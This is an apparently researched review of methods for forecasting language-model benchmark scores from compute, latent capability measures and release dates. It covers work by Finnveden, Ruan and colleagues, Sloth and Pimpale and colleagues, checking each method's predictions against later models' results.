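The choice of scaling law matters most when it changes the compute figures of the old and new models by different amounts. For the GPT-3 models, Finnveden's indirect route gives compute figures that differ from those of the direct route by a factor of 1.6 for the largest model and about 4 for the smallest. The new law also made the forecasts more optimistic before any new scores came in, since it implies that reaching a given loss takes less compute.

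### PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023

The last post in Finnveden's series *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023) added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Google hadn't disclosed PaLM 2's size, but a leak reported by CNBC gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Finnveden thought this was plausibly equivalent to a well-balanced training run of anywhere from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM 2's average score was slightly above the trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end. Google had tested the model with one worked example per question, so Finnveden compared it with GPT-3 and PaLM scores from the same setting. The categories that fell above, on and below the curves were about the same as for PaLM.

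OpenAI's report gave GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks in the earlier posts. Finnveden used Epoch AI's outside estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute and assumed that OpenAI had divided it well between model size and training data. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC (school science questions), matched it on HellaSwag (choosing the most likely ending to a story), and scored below it on DROP (reading questions that often involve arithmetic) and WinoGrande.

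The table shows roughly how large these gaps are. The predictions come from sigmoids fitted by least squares to the eight GPT-3 models' scores, with the floor at chance and the ceiling at 100%. One set of predictions uses actual compute as the horizontal axis, and the other uses the logarithm of the loss above its irreducible minimum, calculated directly from Chinchilla's formula.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Predicted for GPT-4, from compute | Predicted for GPT-4, from loss | GPT-4 | Finnveden's finding |
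|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 97 | 97 | 95.3 | On the curve |
| ARC (Challenge set) | 51.5 | 76 | 84 | 96.3 | Above |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 94 | 97 | 87.5 | Below |
| DROP | 36.5 | 55 | 59 | 80.9 | Below |

The loss-based predictions are as high or higher because they account for GPT-4's larger training dataset as well as its larger number of parameters. On ARC, the loss-based prediction is 8 points higher.

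Whether GPT-4 beat the forecast on DROP depends mostly on whether the fit included PaLM. GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above both predictions, which seems to contradict Finnveden's finding. But Finnveden's 2023 curves also included PaLM, which scored 70.8 on DROP, almost twice GPT-3's score. Adding PaLM's score to the loss-based fit raises the prediction for GPT-4 from 59 to about 78.

Errors in GPT-4's compute estimate can't explain the misses on ARC and WinoGrande. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for that compute, the prediction runs from 72% to 80% on ARC and from 92% to 96% on WinoGrande, and GPT-4's scores fall outside both ranges. On ARC, a change in the test may have raised GPT-4's score. Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to each answer, while OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the options and asked for a letter.

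GPT-4's average over the four benchmarks was on trend, which Finnveden again considered slightly low because training methods had improved since GPT-3. But some scores approached their maximum sooner than the 2020 post suggested. Finnveden had thought models unlikely to beat many of the benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in compute. With about 64 times GPT-3's compute, GPT-4 nearly matched the human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag and got 96.3% on ARC, though it was 6.5 points below people on WinoGrande.

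### The objection to sigmoids

A commenter on the 2023 post argued that sigmoids extrapolate badly and that Finnveden should use the broken power laws of Caballero and colleagues. Finnveden replied that the points looked too noisy to extrapolate from the last few. Finnveden understood the argument for broken power laws to be that how fast models improve from chance doesn't predict how fast they will approach the maximum score, and found this plausible. A practical version might be to fit a separate power law to the scores above about 50%. The commenter then pointed Finnveden to the fitting instructions in Caballero and colleagues' paper.

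The sigmoids' predictions for GPT-4 on WinoGrande were 7 to 9 points too high, so the risk raised in the objection is real. But a broken power law also needs data from beyond a bend, as in the addition experiment by Caballero and colleagues, and hardly any GPT-3 scores were in the top half of the range from chance to a perfect score. The largest GPT-3 model was only a little over halfway up that range on WinoGrande, and about a third of the way up on ARC and DROP. The eight DROP scores rise from 13 to 36.5, with ever smaller gains per tenfold increase in compute, and give no indication that PaLM would score 70.8.

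### What one family can show about later ones

OpenAI's own forecasts for GPT-4 had an easier job. OpenAI trained smaller models with similar methods and used them to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

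A forecast from GPT-3 to PaLM has to account for changes in data, training methods and testing as well as compute. If the new model scores on the predicted curve, compute may have had the expected effect, or better methods may have made up for a curve that was too steep. A miss is just as hard to interpret. One new model gives only one data point per benchmark, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

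The forecasts missed in much the same way for PaLM and PaLM 2, which suggests that the errors weren't just noise. The curves may have had the wrong shape in those categories, or Google's models may have shared strengths and weaknesses that GPT-3 lacked. Because Google developed both, they provide little more than one independent test.

The PaLM comparison is the cleanest of the three because the sigmoids had been public for 16 months and Finnveden did not change them, but Finnveden still had to choose PaLM's position on the axis after its scores came out. By 2023 the fit used a different scaling law and included PaLM, so the later checks mostly tested an updated forecast. The comparisons suggest that curves fitted to one family can give a reasonable estimate of the average score of a model with 8 to 64 times more compute. Errors on single benchmarks reached 10 or 20 points, which is too large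 to forecast a particular skill. In 2024 other researchers avoided some of these problems by fitting many families together and registering their predictions in advance.

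## Predicting stronger models from weaker ones, across model families

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 4B took about a seventh as much compute and scores 57%. Ruan and colleagues tried to explain gaps like this in a set of 77 base models from 21 families. They proposed that all families share the same few underlying capabilities, but that each family converts compute into capability at its own rate. Predictions from measured capability usually had less than half the error of predictions from compute, but a model's capability can be measured only after it has been trained.

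### From compute to capability to score

The proposal consists of three equations. For a model in family f with training compute C, they are

B ≈ γ·S

S ≈ θ_f·log₁₀ C + ν_f

logit(Y) ≈ β·S + α

S is a short list of numbers, the model's capabilities. In the first equation, B is the model's score on a standard benchmark, measured from the average over all models, and γ describes how much that benchmark depends on each capability. The second equation makes capability a straight line in log compute, with a slope θ_f and a starting level ν_f that belong to the family. The third predicts Y, the score on some new task. (The paper uses error rates instead of scores, which only changes signs.)

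The family appears only in the second equation. Once S is known, neither the compute nor the developer should help to predict Y. Putting the second equation into the third gives

logit(Y) ≈ (β·θ_f)·log₁₀ C + (β·ν_f + α)

This is the usual sigmoid in log compute, but with a different slope and midpoint for each family. A pooled fit on compute has to use the same slope and midpoint for all families.

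An invented example with two model families shows what goes wrong. Each family has three models and a single capability, S, which rises exactly linearly with log compute. The logit of a model's score on a new task equals S.

| Log compute | Family A: S | Family A: score | Family B: S | Family B: score | Pooled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | −2 | 12% | 0.5 | 62% | 32% |
| 23 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% | 50% |
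| 24 | 0 | 50% | 1.5 | 82% | 68% |

The data contain no noise, and compute explains all of the variance within each family, but the pooled line has a slope of 0.75 and an R² of only 0.26 on the logit scale. A fit of the four smaller models on compute would predict 68% for both of the largest ones, which is 18 points too high for family A and 14 too low for family B. Fitting the same four models on S instead would predict both exactly.

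### Building PC-1

Ruan and colleagues measured capability by applying principal component analysis to models' scores on eight benchmarks. This method first finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component or PC-1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

The largest weights in PC-1 are 0.55 for GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), 0.45 for MMLU, 0.38 for HellaSwag, 0.35 for HumanEval and 0.34 for ARC. The weights are smaller for WinoGrande (0.24) and its multilingual counterpart XWinograd (0.21), and only 0.08 for TruthfulQA. The researchers centred the scores but did not rescale them, so benchmarks on which models differ widely have more influence on PC-1.

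From Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B, for example, the MMLU score rises by 26 points, which adds 0.45 × 0.26, or 0.12, to PC-1. HumanEval adds 0.06, and the other five benchmarks, excluding GSM8K, add a total of 0.13. The family's fitted line rises by 0.52 over the same tenfold increase in compute. The remaining 0.22, approximately, must come from GSM8K, which implies a gain of about 39 points on that benchmark.

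PC-1 accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three components together account for about 97%. PC-2 mainly separates models good at mathematics and code from those good at HellaSwag, and PC-3 mostly reflects HumanEval scores. Earlier studies found similar structure. David Ilić attributed 85% of the variation on two leaderboards to a single factor, and Burnell and colleagues attributed 82% of the variation on HELM, a broad set of tests, to three factors.

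### Tight lines within families

Ruan and colleagues plot PC-1 against log compute for twelve families. The lines all fit well, but some are more than four times as steep as others.

| Family | Models | Training tokens (trillions) | Rise in PC-1 per tenfold increase in compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| XGLM | 4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
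| BLOOM | 5 | 0.34–0.37 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 5 | 0.3–0.47 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| StarCoder | 4 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Falcon | 4 | 0.35–3.5 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 3 | 2.4–3.0 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Llama | 4 | 1.0–1.4 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 2.4–4.0 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| CodeLlama | 4 | 2.5–3.0 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

A high R² is weak evidence in a family of three models, since three points of pure noise give an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. OPT and Pythia, with eight models each, provide much stronger evidence. Falcon covers the widest range of compute and has the lowest R², possibly because the relationship isn't linear over such a wide range.

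Single benchmarks follow compute less closely than PC-1 does, even within families. The average within-family R² is 0.97 for PC-1 but 0.71 for MMLU, because some families stay near chance at every model size. All eight OPT models score between 24% and 27% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. From the smallest model to the largest, TruthfulQA scores fall from 48% to 33% in Pythia but rise from 38% to 60% in Qwen1.5.

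The paper doesn't give an R² for one line through all the families, but the twelve published lines are enough for a rough estimate. Placing each of the 59 models on its family's line, and allowing for the scatter around that line, gives these results:

| Fit to the 59 models | Constants | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 2 | 0.79 |
| One shared slope, with a starting level for each family | 13 | 0.94 |
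| A separate line for each family | 24 | 0.99 |

Most of the scatter around the pooled line therefore comes from some families scoring higher than others at the same compute, and a smaller part comes from differences in slope. The pooled R² of 0.79 is fairly high because PC-1 combines eight benchmarks and the models' training compute spans a 29,000-fold range. A typical model still scores as if its compute were higher or lower than it was by a factor of nearly 4.

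The pooled slope is also steeper than the shared within-family slope (0.31 versus 0.24). Ho and colleagues found a proportionally similar gap on their capability scale.

### Holding out the larger models

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues predicted the performance of 30 models from the 47 trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for Llama 2 7B. They computed the principal components from those 47 only, so that no information leaked from the test set.

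Four of the tasks came from BIG-bench, and an earlier study had labelled them "emergent", meaning that performance seemed to jump at some scale. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth sigmoid would look like a jump. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of the usual level because too many of the smaller models were already near perfect. They also removed GSM8K from the predictors when the target was an arithmetic task or GSM8K itself.

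The table gives the RMSE on the held-out models in percentage points. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-consistency takes the most common answer from five such attempts.

| Task | Compute | PC-1 alone | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Persian question answering | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
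| 2-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |
| 3-digit addition | 27 | – | 17 |
| 2-digit addition | 22 | – | 6 |
| Phonetic transcription | 65 | – | 31 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 14 | 7 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 8 | – | 5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought | 6 | – | 10 |

Three components predicted better than compute on every task except BIG-Bench Hard with chain of thought. That score averages many hard tasks, and the researchers suggest this reduced noise enough for compute to work well. PC-1 alone is much less reliable, and it did worse than compute on unscrambling and subtraction. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the capability fits for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard include Mistral and Mixtral models whose compute is unknown.

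The published formulas for GSM8K with chain of thought show how much the two approaches can disagree. From its scores on the other benchmarks, BLOOM 176B should get about 9% and Qwen1.5 4B about 37%. The compute curve gives about 37% for BLOOM and 17% for Qwen1.5 4B, so it puts them in the opposite order. (The axis of the compute plot is labelled log₁₀, but its range only makes sense for natural logarithms, which these figures assume.)

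Among the 47 fitted models, replacing compute with three capability components cuts the mean squared error by 78% on GSM8K with chain of thought, about half on unscrambling words and 29% on subtraction. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the capability fit has two more constants. The result also doesn't identify why one family is more capable than another at the same estimated compute. Better data, extra training on mathematics and errors in the compute estimates would all appear as differences in measured capability.

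### How fragile the result is

The error depends a good deal on the number of components. Using four instead of three raises it from 7 points to 17 on GSM8K with chain of thought. The researchers chose three partly because it did best in most of their experiments, so the errors in the table are somewhat optimistic.

They also varied the cutoff, holding out from 60% to 5% of the models. For the four BIG-bench tasks, they did this once with the cutoff set by compute and once with it set by accuracy. Three components had a lower overall error than compute in seven of the eight comparisons, though one of those differences was negligible. The exception was Persian question answering with a compute cutoff.

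The arithmetic results depend on the lower cutoff. At the usual cutoff, predicting 3-digit subtraction from compute gives an error of 5 points, while using three components gives an error of 18. According to the paper's caption, the capability measures still outperform compute at this cutoff, but this is true only of the other three arithmetic tasks.

The choice of families matters too. The team looked for small sets of models that represent the whole collection well, so that other researchers could test fewer models. On GSM8K with chain of thought, the error was 11 points with 12 well-chosen models, 23 with 12 random models, and 40 with 20 random models. Each random set was drawn only once, but the results suggest that pooled fits can predict poorly when they use whichever models happen to be available.

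### Twenty later models

In May 2024 the team published its fitted formulas and promised to test them on models released later. By September it had 20 such models from eight families, including Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 405B used about 450 times as much training compute as the largest model in the main fits.

The formulas predicted the new models' accuracy reasonably well. Over the four BIG-bench tasks and the three versions of GSM8K, errors ranged from 5 to 11 points for formulas using three components and from 9 to 35 for those using compute. These figures seem to combine the new models with the original held-out ones, which hides some of the increase in error. On GSM8K with direct answers, the error rose from 3 points to 5, which implies an error of about 7 on the new models alone if the two groups were simply pooled. The paper describes these predictions as "a bit off".

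According to their changelog, Ruan and colleagues fixed a minor issue in July 2024 that slightly changed their results, so the formulas they tested may not be exactly the ones they preregistered in May.

The team also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks, which weren't part of the preregistration. Predictions from compute were off by 5 points on GPQA, 11 on MATH Level 5, and 16 on BIG-Bench Hard, while predictions from three components were off by 3, 5, and 4. Compute had worked well for BIG-Bench Hard in the earlier test, so the outcome on a benchmark can depend heavily on the models and the scoring.

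### What the better predictor costs

The preregistered formulas convert scores on standard benchmarks into scores on other tasks. To apply them to Llama 3.1 405B, someone first had to run the model on MMLU, HumanEval and the other benchmarks, so Meta could not have used them before training to predict how well a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would perform. The July revision added clarifications on this point, and the paper says its method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

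The comparison with compute is a little unfair, because a model's results on seven or eight tests are a better guide to its result on another test than its training compute is. The test results may also share the same flaws, since a model that has seen benchmark questions in training will look more capable than it is.

Such predictions are still useful when the new test is expensive or the developer keeps its compute secret. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and predicted their overall scores on AgentBench, which tests models as agents on multi-step tasks, with an error of about 1.5 points. On a similar benchmark, AgentBoard, they held out GPT-4 and the error was 6 points. With so few test models, chance can change the error a lot. When they held out the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the error rose to about 8 points and the predictions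 were too low.

Forecasting an untrained model also requires the second equation, which uses a line fitted to the model's own family. The team tried this with compute fits within single families. For Qwen1.5, the error was 2 points on unscrambling words and 7 on Persian question answering. They concluded that such a forecast typically needs at least five models from the family, and that even then it worked on only one of the two tasks.

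### Sloth: learning a family's efficiency from a small sibling

In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this problem. They wanted to predict a large model's benchmark scores before it is trained, using scores from smaller models in the same family. They argue that fitting a separate line for each family is too flexible, because a slope and an intercept for each family and benchmark are hard or impossible to estimate from a few models. They also consider a single pooled curve too rigid, because it ignores the family.

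Their compromise has shared slopes and a separate starting level for each family:

score = g + (1 − g)·σ(w·θ + b)

θ_k = a_k + β₁·log N + β₂·log D + β₃·log N·log D

Here g is the accuracy floor from guessing, θ is a short list of skills, and w and b link those skills to a particular benchmark. Each skill θ_k depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D. The slopes β₁, β₂ and β₃ differ between skills but are the same for every family. Only a_k varies by family, and it accounts for whatever makes that family efficient, such as better data.

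One small model can be enough because testing it on twelve benchmarks gives twelve scores, while its family adds only three unknowns if there are three skills.

Using the same slope for every model family makes some PC-1 predictions less accurate. Adding the average within-family slope of 0.24 to the PC-1 of Llama 2 7B gives a prediction of 0.32 for Llama 2 70B, but the Llama 2 line gives 0.60. Starting from OPT 6.7B, the same method overestimates the PC-1 of OPT 66B by 0.11.

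The last term in the skill equation may reduce such errors. With the number of tokens fixed, a tenfold increase in size raises a skill by β₁ + β₃·log₁₀ D (using base-10 logs), so if β₃ is positive, families trained on more text have steeper lines. The twelve families broadly fit that pattern. The five trained on half a trillion tokens or less have slopes of 0.13 to 0.17 per tenfold increase in compute, while the five Llama and Qwen families, all trained on at least a trillion, have slopes of 0.32 to 0.58. StarCoder fits less well, with a trillion tokens and a slope of 0.19. But the families with more tokens are also mostly newer and have better data, and older models scoring near the floor on MMLU would have flat lines in any case.

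Maia Polo and colleagues expanded the earlier dataset to 30 families and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks, testing one family at a time. They left a family's base version out of the fit when testing its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa. Averaged over families, Sloth's absolute errors were similar to or lower than those of a variant called "Size and Tokens". The reason to use Sloth is therefore as much that it requires little information about a new family as that it is accurate.

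### Confirmation and correction since 2024

Ren and colleagues provide the best independent support for a general capability measure. Their first principal component (PC-1) explains 78% of the variance among base models, nearly the same share as in the original study. The two studies share some models and benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with entirely new data.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which deals with whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, repeats the three equations and the finding that capability predicts better than compute or parameter count. This shows that the approach has caught on, but the paper doesn't replicate the original result.

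The corrections mostly concern how to treat families. Sloth drops the assumption that model size and training data matter only through total compute, and uses shared slopes instead of a separate one for each family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an earlier benchmark scaling method may predict less accurately because it ignores differences between families, and that its predictions lack a basis in underlying capabilities because it ignores correlations between benchmarks.

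## Predicting later models from earlier ones

Ruan and colleagues held out the models with the most compute. Forecasting next year's scores is a different problem, because the models are newer and their developers may have changed data and methods. Pimpale and colleagues tested such forecasts with a backtest in date order. Predictions from training compute were within about 10 points of later models' scores, and predictions from release date were within about 15. For record-setting models alone, the two were about equally accurate. Some very crude guesses would have been nearly as accurate, though, so the backtest is weak evidence for any of the methods.

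### Testing in date order

The dataset has 38 chat models, released between March 2023 and September 2024. Each has scores on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

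The backtest uses an expanding window, in which each fit covers all the groups released so far. With 38 models, the four groups might contain 11, 9, 9 and 9:

| Step | Models used for the fit | Models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, from March 2023 to January 2024 | 9, from February to early April 2024 |
| 2 | The same 11 and the next 9 | 9, from April to June 2024 |
| 3 | All 29 so far | 9, from June to September 2024 |

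The researchers never fit a curve to models released after the ones it predicts. When PC-1 is the predictor, they also recalculate it at each step from the data available by then, excluding the benchmark they are predicting.

The errors over all models, three steps and six benchmarks were:

| Predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.080 |
| Log compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

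Forecasters can know or guess only compute and release date before a model exists. Of those two, compute did clearly better.

A simple baseline for these numbers uses no curve and guesses that every new model will get the average score of all earlier ones. On the scores that Pimpale and colleagues published, this baseline has an error of 0.11 if we average the RMSEs of the 18 separate tests, and 0.13 if we pool all the errors. Predictions from log compute were therefore slightly to moderately better than the baseline, while those from release date were worse.

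The average also mixes very different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Range of scores | Error of the constant guess | New records in the three test periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 24–87% | 0.19 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 30–73% | 0.14 | 4 |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 0–38% | 0.10 | 2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 23–38% | 0.04 | 3 |
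| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 33–51% | 0.04 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 11–56% | 0.14 | 4 |

Scores on GPQA and MuSR varied so little that almost any sensible method would look accurate, so including these two benchmarks lowers every predictor's average error.

Some of the input scores are also wrong. Qwen2.5 72B, the strongest model in the last group on MMLU-Pro, is listed at 1% on MATH Level 5, but Epoch AI measured it at 58%. Gemma 2 27B is also listed at 1%. Scores this low for strong models probably reflect answer formatting, and no curve based on compute could have predicted them.

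The compute figures have problems too. For DBRX, a mixture-of-experts model from Databricks, the dataset counts all 132 billion parameters, although only about 36 billion are active. It lists 2 trillion training tokens for OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, but no token count for Mistral 7B itself.

The inflated DBRX compute figure is the highest in the dataset. By the recorded figures, DBRX is the only one of the 27 predicted models with more compute than every model used to predict it. The backtest therefore mainly shows how well a compute curve fitted to earlier models predicts later ones. It provides little evidence about extrapolation to larger training runs, which Ruan and colleagues tested more directly.

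### Why release date does badly on ordinary models

Developers release small and large models at the same time. In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 17% on MMLU-Pro, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 56%. A curve based on release date has to predict nearly the same score for both models. Qwen2.5 72B used about 144 times as much compute by the 6 × N × D rule, so a curve based on compute can predict different scores for them.

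This advantage mostly disappears among the best models. Without the small models, later releases tend to have used more compute. Release date then reflects compute as well as improvements in data and training methods, which a compute curve leaves out. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is why release date might work as a predictor for leading models.

### Errors on the best models

They were mainly interested in these leading models, so they ran a second backtest that counted errors only for models on the frontier. A model is on the frontier if no model with less compute (or an earlier release date) outscored it.

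They also tried going through a measure of general capability. This two-step method first fits a straight line to the frontier, with x as compute or date and z as Elo or PC-1:

z = cx + d

It then fits a sigmoid from capability to the benchmark score y, using all the models:

y = σ(ez + f)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also a sigmoid in x, so the two-step curve is no more flexible than the direct one. The two-step method may still help because its second step can be fitted to every model, while a direct fit uses only the few on the frontier.

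| Method | From log compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The paper concludes that release date outperforms compute overall. That is true of the two-step methods, but in the direct comparison compute is ahead by 0.006, which is far too little to matter with so few models.

Predicting from compute through Elo gave the worst result, possibly in part because small models improved quickly at chatting. Gemma 2 2B has an Elo of 1140, compared with 1093 for Llama 2 70B, which used about 35 times as much compute. Gemma's MMLU-Pro score is only one point higher. A line fitted to the compute and Elo of 2023 models would miss this improvement in chatting, though the paper doesn't say whether that caused the large error.

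The tests of compute and date use different sets of models. Nine models are on the MMLU-Pro frontier by date, including Llama 2 70B, Yi 34B and Llama 3 70B. Over the full dataset, only two of them, Qwen2 72B and Qwen2.5 72B, are also on the frontier by compute. The other models on the compute frontier are mostly small, efficient ones such as Microsoft's Phi-3 series. The date curve describes the best scores anyone had achieved by a given month, and the compute curve the best scores for a given amount of training compute.

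A later model can also remove an earlier one from the compute frontier. In August 2023, WizardLM 70B was on the frontier for MMLU-Pro, with a score of 34%. Three months later, Yi 34B scored 41% with less compute, removing WizardLM 70B from the frontier. This can't happen when the frontier is defined by release date, because a later model doesn't affect whether an earlier one held the record.

### How picking record-setters flatters the fit

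Pimpale and colleagues found that PC-1 and Elo were "surprisingly linear" along the frontier, with an R² above 0.91 against both compute and date. Some of this linearity comes from how they chose the points. Scores on a frontier can't fall as compute or date increases, so they always fit a straight line fairly well. For example, four evenly spaced points whose scores never fall have an R² of at least 0.60.

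The effect is clear in the MMLU-Pro data. A straight line fitted to the scores of all 38 models by release date has an R² of 0.24. When the fit includes only the nine models that set a new record, the R² is 0.93.

Scores did improve over time. Nine of the 38 models set a record, whereas about four would have done so on average if the scores had come in random order. But the 0.93 measures how smoothly the record rose, not how much of the difference between models is explained by release date.

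The same thing can happen in studies that don't mention a frontier test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the highest score so far on each benchmark. It reports that frontier performance rose monotonically from 2020 to 2025, but a running maximum can never decrease.

Selection affects the backtest as well as the fit. The backtest skips any group with no frontier models on a benchmark, so it doesn't penalize a forecast of rapid progress when progress stops. On MuSR, for example, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model scored 51% in January 2024, and none of the later models beat it. A rising curve would have become more and more wrong over the next eight months. But with date as the input, MuSR had no frontier models to test, so it was left out of the average error. Comparing the forecast with the best score so far at the end of each period would avoid this.

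The sample is also tiny. By date, the three test periods contain about 15 new records over the six benchmarks, all set by just seven models. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B account for eight of them. (The researchers' rule also lets in ties and some models released on the same day as a better one, so their count may be a little higher.)

The test periods are also short. Two of them last about two months, so the record has little time to move. On MMLU-Pro it went from 41% at the end of the first group to 45%, then 54%, then 56%. A forecaster who assumed at each step that the record wouldn't move would have had an error on those 15 records of about 0.08 if we average the test periods and 0.12 if we pool the records. The best date-based method had an error of 0.082 and the direct one 0.125. It's hard to see how this backtest could show that any of the date-based methods work. Pimpale and colleagues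 acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods, yet they forecast one to three years ahead.

### Why the agent forecasts use dates

They then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from GitHub, Cybench tests hacking skills, and RE-Bench tests machine learning research. For all three, they predicted Elo from release date and then the benchmark score from Elo. PC-1 had done better in the backtest, but they used Elo because almost all leading models had a rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1.

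They dropped compute because developers no longer published it for most frontier models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. All 35 open models had an estimate, but none had a result on METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks agents can complete. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a Time Horizons result. Costa also warns against treating the missing compute figures as random, since disclosure depends on the developer and the model's release date.

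Agent scores pose another difficulty for compute curves because they depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Pimpale and colleagues built a simple scaffold with two command-line tools and a file editor, and limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Training compute can't explain any of that gap, because both scores come from the same model.

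They therefore made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and for the best ones available.

### What happened to the forecasts

For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best. (Their introduction gives 55% and 85%.) Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best results at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people:

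| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffold | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best scaffolds was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The people surveyed made almost the same errors. The AI Futures Project also overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, forecasting 85% by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

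On RE-Bench, the human forecasters predicted the result far more accurately than the curve did. However, the curve's prediction was for models with little work put into their scaffolding, and the 1.13 figure comes from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 76.8% of a version of SWE-bench Verified that gives every model only a basic command line, according to a chart on Simon Willison's weblog. That is almost 23 points above the forecast. The model ran with a high reasoning setting, so it probably used more compute per answer than the models in the original fit, and the forecast didn't account for that difference.

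Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts of when models would reach 90% followed the same pattern. With the best scaffolds, they expected 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That was about right: Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an aggregator's table from April, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and the next model at 85%. With simple scaffolds, they expected 90% in January 2028. Models got there at least 16 months earlier, since Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% by 1 September 2026 using Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold.

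These comparisons are rough because some simple scaffolds are simpler than others. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

All of these results test the date method. The agent forecasts didn't use compute figures, so we can't tell from their hits and misses whether a curve fitted to training compute would have done better or worse.

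### Newer backtests that do use compute

Zhang and colleagues used training compute in rolling tests of thousands of models from many developers. Most other recent backtests cover only one model family or one set of training runs.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicts how often Pythia 12B, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, solves the problems on a benchmark. It fits a curve to Pythia models trained with less compute, including versions saved partway through training, then lowers the compute limit to see how much worse the forecast gets. Forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all the models were below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. Since the models in this test came from one family, a fit that pools several families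 probably can't be trusted over a longer range.

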